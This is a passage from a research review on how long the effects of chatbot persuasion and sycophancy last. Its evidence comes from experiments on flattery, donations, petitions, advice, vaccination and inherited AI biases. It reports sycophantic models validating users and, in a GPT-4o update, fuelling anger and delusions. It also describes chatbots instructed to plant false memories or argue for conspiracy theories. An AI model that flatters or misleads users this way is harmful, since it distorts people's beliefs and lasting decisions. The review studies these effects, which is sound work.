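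The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push those choices further apart.

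The researchers' explanation is that a flattering chatbot can still mention something the person had overlooked. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people's choices converged less but ended up no further apart than without a chat. So sycophancy had an effect, but useful information usually outweighed it. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

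This is a strong result for the decisions it covers, but most of those were unlike a quarrel with a friend. Someone deciding how to divide savings between two accounts has little pride at stake. In a quarrel, the chatbot also has only the user's account of the other person. And in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more confident even as their choices moved away from their initial leanings, so measuring only choices would have missed the rise in confidence.

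Validation may also leave people with little to remember. If a chatbot tells a man he was right to walk out of a family dinner, but gives no reason he hadn't thought of, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the change in his view will wear off sooner than one based on arguments. The woman with the curt emails and the people who heard one-sided facts about gun control did get something to remember, so the effect of plain praise might fade quickly while the effect of selected evidence lasts.

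The good feeling may fade fastest. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that measured a feeling again later, though it didn't study flattery. Democrats who had a five-minute chat about how Republicans think about environmental policy felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards than people who had chatted about cats and dogs. When 924 of the 1,104 participants returned a week later, most of the extra warmth was gone, but a small difference of about 0.15 standard deviations remained. A warm feeling about oneself could fade at a similar rate, although it might last longer because people may think about themselves more often than about Republicans.

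Ibrahim and colleagues describe honest friends as a possible buffer against a chatbot's validation. Someone who was there for a quarrel, for example, can say that they saw it differently. The three-week experiment gives this idea some support, because people with the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with others, so their friends still had the chance to disagree. But people may not tell their friends about a quarrel, and friends who hear only one side often take that side.

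### Using persuasion as a guide

Without a follow-up on validation, any estimate of how long its effect lasts is an extrapolation from the persuasion experiments, and the estimates vary widely. If the 17 pp effect on people's sense of being in the right faded like the average changes in political opinion, 36% to 57% of it (6 to 10 pp) would remain after about a month, and 14% (a little over 2 pp) after five to ten months. If it lasted as well as the fall in conspiracy beliefs appeared to, most of it would remain after two months.

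These calculations treat the gap between a flattered and a criticised group as the effect of flattery. The starting effect could be much smaller when compared with having no conversation. The calculations also assume that the control group does not change, but people often calm down in the weeks after a quarrel. If flattery prevents them from calming down, its effect could grow after the chat, and none of the persuasion experiments is a good guide to whether this happens.

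Even an effect that fades within a month may last too long when two friends have quarrelled. If a chatbot tells a woman she was right, she might be once more willing to apologise by the fifth week, and a survey would show that most of the effect had gone, but her friend may have stopped answering her messages by then.

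## What happens to decisions taken on a chatbot's advice?

A decision can last long after the belief behind it has faded. If a chatbot convinces a man that he doesn't need his blood pressure tablets and he stops taking them, he may have forgotten its arguments a month later, but he will stay off the tablets unless he decides to start again.

Few experiments on AI persuasion have measured both what people did and whether they were later willing to do it again. One that did involved a charity and £1.

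### A pound for Save the Children

As part of their comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,888 people had a text conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, with a model about something non-political. The fundraisers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years.

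People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group (interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and people who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. This time neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

The charity kept the first donations, though, regardless of how the donors felt months later. The conversations with the 1,528 people in the AI group had raised about £325 more than neutral chats with the same people would have.

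Some of the extra willingness to give may have lasted until the follow-up without being detected. The first estimate was already uncertain by almost 5p in either direction, partly because the control group had only 341 people. If 14% of the effect had remained, as with political opinions in the same project, people would have given about 3p more, which is probably too small a difference for a follow-up of this size to detect. Some people may also have kept the second pound because they felt they had already given their share.

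### Signing a petition without changing one's mind

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign one of several real petitions, for example against facial recognition or for the protection of trees. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the campaign.

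Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the campaign about 8p more of their bonus.

The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when, where and how they would act got more signatures (21.2 points).

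These correlations are imprecise. With only eight strategies, a standard approximation puts the true correlation in the second experiment anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, which leaves little variation for opinions to explain. And the correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so the people who signed may still have been the ones whose opinions changed.

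In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it, so the conversation led them to act on a view they already held.

If a sycophantic model tells a woman who is already half decided on leaving her partner that leaving is right, her opinion may hardly change, but she may leave this week when she otherwise never would have. A survey of opinions would find almost no effect, because it wouldn't record that she left.

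Attitude retention, the share of an opinion shift that remains after a given time, doesn't measure how long decisions last. In a hypothetical case, one chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain after a month, but nobody acts on them. A second chatbot shifts opinions by 1 point, and that shift disappears within a week, but by then 20 of every 100 users have signed a two-year contract. Attitude retention is 40% for the first chatbot and zero for the second, even though only the second leaves some users bound by a contract.

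### Advice about health, work and relationships

Petitions and small donations differ from the decisions people bring to a chatbot in private. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to those decisions. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Around 95% came back two to three weeks later.

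By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, because GPT-4o gives advice on those too. The 75.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the chatbot's effect, and even the 16-point gap is hard to interpret, because trying a new running route is a different sort of act from confronting one's sister. Some people would have done the same thing anyway. If GPT-4o told a woman to see her doctor when she already planned to, she could truthfully report that she had followed its advice.

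People were not clearly less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. The stakes score combined an AI grader's ratings of how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advised action was. More than 60% of people given high-stakes advice said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the consequences.

That conclusion is a little strong for the data. The estimate points towards people following advice less when the stakes are higher, and its interval (−0.17 to 0.01) only just includes zero. The combined score also can't show what people do with irreversible advice, because advice that is easy to undo can still score highly if it takes a lot of time.

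In another exploratory analysis, people reported following advice more often after conversations in which the model flattered them more, although an overall sycophancy score showed no clear relationship. The researchers didn't randomly vary the flattery, so the link may exist only because people who invite praise are more inclined to act.

Following the chatbot's advice had no measurable benefit over a chat about hobbies. People who discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the control group right afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

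The advice in this experiment was mostly sound. The researchers filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them, and estimated that without the filter about 1% of participants would have seen at least one. People might resist worse advice. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI when the justification for it was poor. But advice from a sycophantic model may not seem poor to users, because it matches what they were hoping to do.

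### Intending, reporting and doing

Luettgau and colleagues relied on what people said they had done, and people may misremember or give the answer they think researchers want. For vaccination, researchers can check what people say against official records.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. As far as the parents knew, their children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes most cervical cancers. Some parents chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which encouraged vaccination and addressed their main reason for holding back. Others read official leaflets, and a control group got nothing.

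Right after the chat, parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating had risen by 0.33 or 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot's style, compared with 0.53 for the leaflets. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intention, but the leaflets still had a modest one. Neither the chatbots nor the leaflets led more parents to report a vaccination. A small later effect on vaccination is possible, because around 31% of parents gave no answer about their intentions at 45 days, and that may be too soon for a family to have arranged an appointment.

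A trial in China had nearly the opposite result. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes either to usual care or to two weeks' access to a chatbot built on GPT-4. They analysed 2,671 parents of girls in these classes:

| Outcome | How the researchers knew | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
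| Willing to vaccinate, before | survey | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| Willing to vaccinate, after | survey | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Asked a health professional about it | survey | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Booked a vaccination | survey | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Daughter vaccinated | official records | 1.3% | 0.1% |

More parents in the chatbot group booked a vaccination or vaccinated, but the chatbot had no detectable effect on willingness to vaccinate. The researchers found no effect even though they counted every parent who had booked or vaccinated as strongly willing, which should have raised willingness in the chatbot group.

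The usual summary of this trial, 7.1% against 1.8%, combines vaccinations with bookings, and most of the total is bookings that parents reported themselves. The only verified outcomes were 18 vaccinations, 17 of them in the chatbot group. The trial ended after two weeks, but parents often wait half a year or longer for the version of the vaccine that most of them prefer, so nobody knows how many bookings led to vaccinations. The chatbot group also got a reminder with a link every four days, and the reminders alone may have prompted some parents to act.

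Chatbots may mostly help willing people to act, as in the petition experiments, which would help explain why the two trials had different results. About seven in ten of the Chinese parents were willing at the start, and their chatbot could tell them where and how to book. The parents in the other trial began with an average likelihood of 27 out of 100, and three minutes of argument didn't lead them to visit a clinic.

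A trial of COVID vaccination fits this pattern too. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* used the health ministry's register to see who got their next dose within four weeks. The chatbot increased vaccination more than a one-way reminder did. Everyone in the trial had already received at least one dose.

Trials that measure only attitudes can't show how many people act on a chatbot's advice. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports 2022 experiments in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in which people used chatbots for a week. In Hong Kong, 26% of the chatbot users responsible for an unvaccinated child became less accepting of the vaccine, compared with 12% of the control group. In Thailand, fewer chatbot users than controls lost confidence that the vaccine works. Because the experiments covered several groups and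 outcomes, some of these differences could be due to chance.

A chatbot can more easily prompt a single act, such as a parent agreeing to a vaccination, than maintain a habit such as a diet, which requires the same decision every day. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), 81 people completed a seven-week trial in which they logged their meals daily and used a nutrition chatbot at least five times a week. The language-model features had little or no effect on what they ate, though the trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit.

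### Can an act preserve the belief behind it?

Acting on a belief might also make the belief last longer. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict, and that they often resolve the conflict by changing the belief. A woman who resigned because a chatbot agreed that her manager wanted her gone now has a reason to go on believing it, because if she was wrong, she gave up her job for nothing.

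In a classic experiment, Jack Brehm asked people to rate household appliances and then choose one of two to keep. Afterwards they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen later pointed out that some of this shift would appear even if choosing changed nothing. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals which item the person preferred, so later ratings will tend to favor that item more.

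The donation experiment is a weak test of self-justification. If giving money made people see themselves as supporters of Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI should also have given more the second time, but there was no detectable effect. However, people have little need to justify giving away 50p, and self-justification should matter most after choices that require a large sacrifice. The follow-up also measured a second donation, not people's beliefs about the charity.

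Some evidence points the other way. In the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, the Claude users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages hadn't convinced themselves that they had been right. But those are only the users who came back and said so, and users who had justified the message to themselves would have had less reason to mention it.

To test whether signing a petition preserves a belief shaped by a chatbot, researchers could have everyone talk to the same chatbot and offer a random half the chance to sign. If signing preserves the belief, that half should retain more of it a month later. Comparing people who signed with people who didn't wouldn't test this, because the signers were probably keener from the start. The petition experiments can't show whether signing has a lasting effect, because they measured everything in a single session.

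An act can also preserve a belief by changing what the person sees afterwards. Everyone who signed a petition agreed to get emails from the campaign, which will keep making its case to them. The woman who resigned no longer receives friendly messages from her manager that might have changed her mind. The man who stopped his tablets probably feels fine, since high blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, and he may take this as proof that he never needed them. Their beliefs can last even if they never justify what they did. No experiment with a chatbot seems to have measured this effect either, although it may matter more than self-justification for decisions that change a person's daily life.

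### What it costs to undo a decision

Here are some decisions, roughly from the cheapest to undo to the impossible:

| Decision | What undoing it takes | What remains even then |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an odd diet | eating differently tomorrow | usually little |
| Paying for a course | a refund, if the seller allows one | any part the seller keeps |
| Stopping a medicine | restarting it, perhaps with a doctor's help | harm done in the meantime |
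| Resigning | the employer's consent, or a new job | lost pay and seniority |
| Ending a relationship | the other person's consent | the hurt, and some lost trust |
| Revealing a friend's secret | nothing can undo it | everything |

The persuasion experiments are a reasonable guide to how long the decisions in the first row last. Someone who loses faith in a diet will probably stop following it, so the decision lasts about as long as the belief. For decisions further down the table, a change of mind only makes the person want to undo the decision. Whether they can depends on sellers, employers and former partners, and estimates of how long beliefs last don't measure what those people will do.

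A chatbot's advice can affect both whether someone makes a decision and whether they later reverse it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a conflict after sycophantic replies. A man who leaves his partner usually has to admit some fault to get back together, so the same conversation could both push him to leave and make him slower to apologise.

The verified acts in these experiments were mostly small. An act can be hard to reverse and still matter little, as with a 21p donation. Almost the only evidence on resignations, break-ups and stopped medicines is the self-reports in the British advice experiment. Researchers can't ethically tell a random half of their participants to quit their jobs, but they could recruit people already considering it, randomly assign them to an ordinary or a less sycophantic chatbot, and check some months later who had resigned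 and who had tried to get their jobs back.

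## What stays in users once a faulty system is withdrawn?

When a company withdraws a faulty model, its users still face the kinds of questions it helped them with. Researchers have copied this situation in a few experiments by giving people an AI with a known fault, taking it away and checking whether they kept making its mistakes. In most of these experiments, people saw only labels or pictures and had no conversation with the AI. In all but one, researchers tested people again within a few minutes.

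### Repeating the errors of an AI that is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a patient was ill if dark cells outnumbered light ones, and for the other half it was the reverse. Some participants also saw a label above each picture giving what they believed was an AI's diagnosis. The researchers had written the labels themselves, making them correct for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. People without labels misjudged those ten pictures only about 6% of the time.

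Then the labels disappeared, and people judged more pictures alone. The 2023 paper includes two experiments of this kind. Three years later, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran the test again and warned some people beforehand that an AI can make mistakes. This is how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong:

| Experiment | AI on | AI off | Comparison group without the AI | Share of the effect left |
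|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | 45% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% (first phase only) | about 87% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% | 58% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 4%, then 6% | 32% |

In the 2023 paper's second experiment, for example, the AI's effect fell from 29 percentage points to 13. The 87% is the roughest figure because the comparison group in the experiment behind it received the AI's advice in the second phase, so only that group's first-phase errors could be used for comparison. All four shares are probably a little high. People followed the AI more as the first phase went on, so the average for that phase understates the AI's influence just before it was withdrawn.

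People seem to have learned a false rule as well as a habit of copying. After the AI's labels were removed, they also judged pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. In the 2023 paper's second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these pictures in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for those who hadn't. The labels were apparently the closest thing to feedback people had during the main task, so it was reasonable for them to treat the labels as information about where illness begins.

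In the third 2023 experiment, 81% of participants said they had spotted mistakes in the AI's advice, yet those who had used the AI first went on to make nearly as many errors without it as with it.

The advance warning may have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With the AI off, warned people made fewer errors than unwarned people (15% against 24%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute rely on comparisons with people who had never used the AI, from whom only the unwarned group differed significantly. The warned group's true error rate could easily lie between those of the other two groups.

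The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but people completed each experiment in one sitting, and the third 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes on average. These results show that people can keep making a system's error for a few minutes after the system is withdrawn, when nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

### Biases people learn without noticing

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how bias passes between people and AI. Fifty people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI model trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people then did the task with this model. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the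 time before working with it and 56.3% of the time while working with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block.

On each trial, these people gave their own answer before they saw the model's, so copying that answer can't explain the rise. But the model was present throughout, so the experiment shows that people learn a bias from AI but doesn't show that they keep it once the model is gone.

Another experiment in the same paper, with 100 people, did test participants after the AI's output was removed. Participants repeatedly picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while others saw abstract patterns. White men made up 85% of the generated pictures. When participants chose again without the pictures, the share of white men among their choices rose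 from 32.4% to 38.2% in the group that had seen them and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the other group, so the pictures shifted choices by about 7 points. Participants made the second round of choices right after the viewing, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish how long such effects last.

People can also underestimate how much a biased algorithm influences them. In a task about moving dots, participants said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their answers by the same amount.

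More recent work on language models mostly studies people while they are still using the models. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people wrote stories with a model that suggested words running against stereotypes. The stories remained stereotypical, which is a reason not to expect a better model to correct its users. But the participants probably already held those stereotypes, so the experiment doesn't measure what an earlier model left behind.

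### False memories a week after a chatbot interview

Only one of the experiments that withdrew a faulty AI combined a real conversation with a later follow-up. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them then talked to a GPT-4 chatbot introduced as a police AI. It asked 25 questions, including five that contained a false detail. One question was about a camera where the robbers had parked their car, although they had arrived on foot.

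When a participant accepted the false detail, the chatbot confirmed it, elaborated on it and sometimes praised the participant's attention. It could also push back against participants who resisted. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

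The other participants answered the same questions in a written survey, answered them for a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or had no interview. All of them then took a memory test, and 194 of the 200 took it again a week later. These are the shares of the five false details that people reported remembering:

| Interview | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
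| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories in the GPT-4 group stayed the same, and suggest that memories planted by a chatbot may be unusually stable. But false memories increased in the group without an interview, which narrowed the gap between the groups. A change in the neutral group also narrowed the gap in the experiment on psychology myths. The effect of the GPT-4 interview fell from 25.6 points to 16.4, so 64% of it remained. With about 50 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the later effect runs from 7 to 26 points, so anywhere from under a third to all of the effect could have remained.

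The memory test may have partly narrowed the gap between the groups. It asked everyone about the false details, including whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. A week later, some people who had not been interviewed may have remembered the tattoo from the test and thought they had seen it in the video. If so, a comparison group that took only the later test would have had fewer false memories, and the interview's remaining effect would have looked larger.

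The GPT-4 group also stayed more confident in the false memories than people who had no interview. On a scale from 0 to 3, the group's confidence was 1.02 right after the interview and 1.12 a week later, compared with 0.48 and 0.68 for those without an interview.

The scripted chatbot asked the same misleading questions as the GPT-4 chatbot but did not react to the answers, so the difference between them gives a rough estimate of what the reactions added. That difference was 9.6 points at first and 8.4 a week later, though the later estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference could be zero. This is about as close as any experiment has come to measuring how long a chatbot's agreement affects someone. It still differs considerably from validating a user's own beliefs, because the GPT-4 chatbot introduced the false details itself and contradicted people who rejected them.

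This early result comes from a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and that the researchers had instructed to mislead. No published experiment seems to have repeated the interview with a current model. The model's age matters much less for the tissue experiments, because they did not use a real AI.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known withdrawal of a sycophantic model is OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update it released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported outright delusions and destructive ideas.

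OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. By the next day the free version of ChatGPT was back on an earlier model, and paying users were due to follow within hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The faulty version was therefore in use for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but not all of them would have used the updated model, and many of those who did were presumably asking about routine matters such as spreadsheets or recipes.

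OpenAI admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its training had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. People often like a flattering reply when they read it, and a rating given then can't show whether they later regret following it.

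Ratings of this kind could also carry a fault from one model to the next, much as the bias about sad faces passed from people to a model and back. If users get used to flattery and rate it more highly, a later model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them again. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The remedies OpenAI announced all concerned the model or the product, including better training, instructions that steer the model away from sycophancy, and more safeguards for honesty. No one seems to have published a follow-up of the people who used the faulty version, so it is unknown how many acted on its encouragement or still believed a month later what it had told them.

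Even a good follow-up would not have measured the effect of removing sycophancy altogether, because the rollback moved people from an extremely agreeable model back to an earlier GPT-4o that was still fairly agreeable. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots also often side with users who have behaved badly, so the restored model may have gone on confirming some of what people had heard during those four days.

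### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI later removed GPT-4o entirely, and some users wanted it back. OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The company reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says some of these customers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

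OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February 2026. Its stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates how popular the model was among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes.

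Some reactions to GPT-4o's retirement read like mourning. One user called the model "the substrate under thousands of relationships, late-night talks, songs, coping strategies" in a post reproduced in Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) describes people grieving on Reddit, and TechRadar's *Time to cancel* (2026) reports anger at OpenAI.

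Some users have posted about missing a chatbot model after it was replaced, which shows that attachment to a model can outlast it. The posts don't show how common this is, because users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. They also don't show that anyone kept a false belief they got from the model, since a person can miss a chatbot's warmth and no longer believe what it said.

Withdrawing a faulty model may not stop people from using it. After protests in August 2025, customers got a withdrawn model back in a day. When GPT-4o was retired in February 2026, developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface. A user who is attached enough to a model may find a way to keep using it, and would then not be in the same position as people whose AI was switched off.

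### Delusional beliefs after long chatbot use

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality. Clinicians, reporters and lawyers have described people who developed delusions while using chatbots for long periods. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article about chatbots and mental health, says many clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift towards delusions over days or weeks.

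The most informative case about how long such beliefs last comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother. She was taking prescribed stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had barely slept and was using a chatbot intensively. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. The delusions went away after she was hospitalized and took antipsychotic medication.

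The woman's delusions returned three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* adds that she had lost sleep while travelling and now also feared the chatbot was taking control of her phone. She went back to hospital, responded to medication again and left after three days, planning to use AI only for work.

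A follow-up two months after her first hospital stay might have recorded the belief as gone. A single follow-up can miss a belief that fades and then returns, which matters more for psychosis than for opinions on tuition fees.

We can't tell from her case what ended the delusions or brought them back, because too much changed at once. Medication, rest and time away from the chatbot could each have helped her recover. Before the relapse, she was off the medication, sleeping less, taking stimulants and talking to the chatbot. No published case seems to describe someone who stopped using a chatbot without any other treatment and then reported how long the belief took to fade.

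Other case reports also leave the chatbot's causal role unclear. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The doctors attributed the psychosis itself to substances, but the chatbot may still have made things worse, for example by giving him a reason to distrust his doctors.

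Sometimes the illness comes before heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he was referred for treatment. He showed limited improvement over six weeks of medication, and during that time he began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot might have slowed his recovery, or he might have withdrawn into it because he wasn't recovering. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's vulnerabilities and a chatbot's sycophancy and errors work together, but calls this explanation provisional.

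These reports can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found these people through announcements, word of mouth and a support organisation, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. That is a sensible way to learn what such conversations look like, but every log in the sample would show signs of delusion even if delusions were rare among users.

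Adding up the reports would not solve this either, because some people appear in several of them. Participants in the chat log study had also appeared in prominent news stories. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, summarises the case of a health worker on stimulants who believed her dead brother was contacting her. This case looks very much like that of the San Francisco patient.

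Becker's Behavioral Health also cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given month, which would be hundreds of thousands of people. This is closer to a measure of frequency, but it includes people who would have these signs without ChatGPT. To find out whether the chatbot adds cases, we would need the rate among similar people who don't use it.

An extract on Slashdot from a *Wall Street Journal* report mentions dozens of potential cases, several suicides and at least one murder, as well as wrongful-death lawsuits. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight suits claiming that GPT-4o's affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These are allegations, and although a court may eventually decide what harmed a particular person, its judgment would not show how often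 this happens to others. The OECD page also presents GPT-4o's retirement as a response to the suits, whereas OpenAI attributed it to low use.

Better evidence may come from a study that UCSF is planning with Stanford University, described in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The researchers want to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. Dated logs could show whether a patient's delusion began before or after it appeared in the chatbot's replies, and whether it faded when the conversations stopped or only once treatment began.

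## Can a later correction undo the change?

Researchers had a chatbot talk people into a conspiracy theory, then corrected what it had told them in the same session. Belief in the theory fell below its starting level, but nobody seems to have checked whether it stayed there.

Costello and colleagues ran these experiments, published in 2026, with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory (they rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100). The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In the first two studies, the models were versions of GPT-4o, and about a quarter of the checkable claims they made in support of a theory were false.

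Everyone who had heard the case for their theory then went through a corrective debrief. They first read that the AI may have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they understood this. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. These are the average changes in belief, in percentage points:

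| | Study 1 (1,092 people) | Study 2 (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change during the corrective debrief | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Other group, after the model argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The first three rows don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted some figures for people's starting beliefs.) One participant's belief in Study 2 that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the debrief. In a later study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and the debrief reversed that too.

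The false claims could have had a lasting effect even if people ended up believing the theory less than they did at the start. The debrief also gave people reasons to doubt the theory, which lower belief even in people who were never misled. In Study 1, people who heard only the case against the theory finished about 6 points lower than those whom the model first misled and then corrected. In Study 2, they finished almost 10 points lower. Part of that gap could be a lasting effect of the false claims, and part could arise because the debrief was a weaker argument, since it had to rebut particular statements rather than the whole theory.

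Conditions also favoured the correction. It came straight after a conversation that typically lasted less than six minutes, before anyone had repeated the theory to a friend or acted on it. It told people outright that the AI had probably misled them. They rated their belief again immediately, and the paper reports no later survey. They could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for, although Costello and colleagues think such guesses matter little in online experiments.

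### How long the correction has to last

If the correction fades faster than the false belief, people could end up above their starting level after all. Suppose the two effects simply add up. Let $m(t)$ be the share of the misleading conversation's effect that remains after time $t$, and $c(t)$ the share of the correction's effect. For Study 1, the distance from the starting belief is then:

$$13.6\,m(t)-19.2\,c(t)$$

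This stays at or below zero only while $c(t)$ is at least 71% of $m(t)$, because 13.6 divided by 19.2 is 0.71. With the figures from Study 2, the threshold is 77%. If 40% of the misleading effect and 20% of the correction remained after a month, people would be 1.6 points above where they began. If the misleading effect did not fade and two thirds of the correction did, they would be about 7 points above. Real beliefs may not work like this, since someone who learns that a document was forged may drop the whole idea for good.

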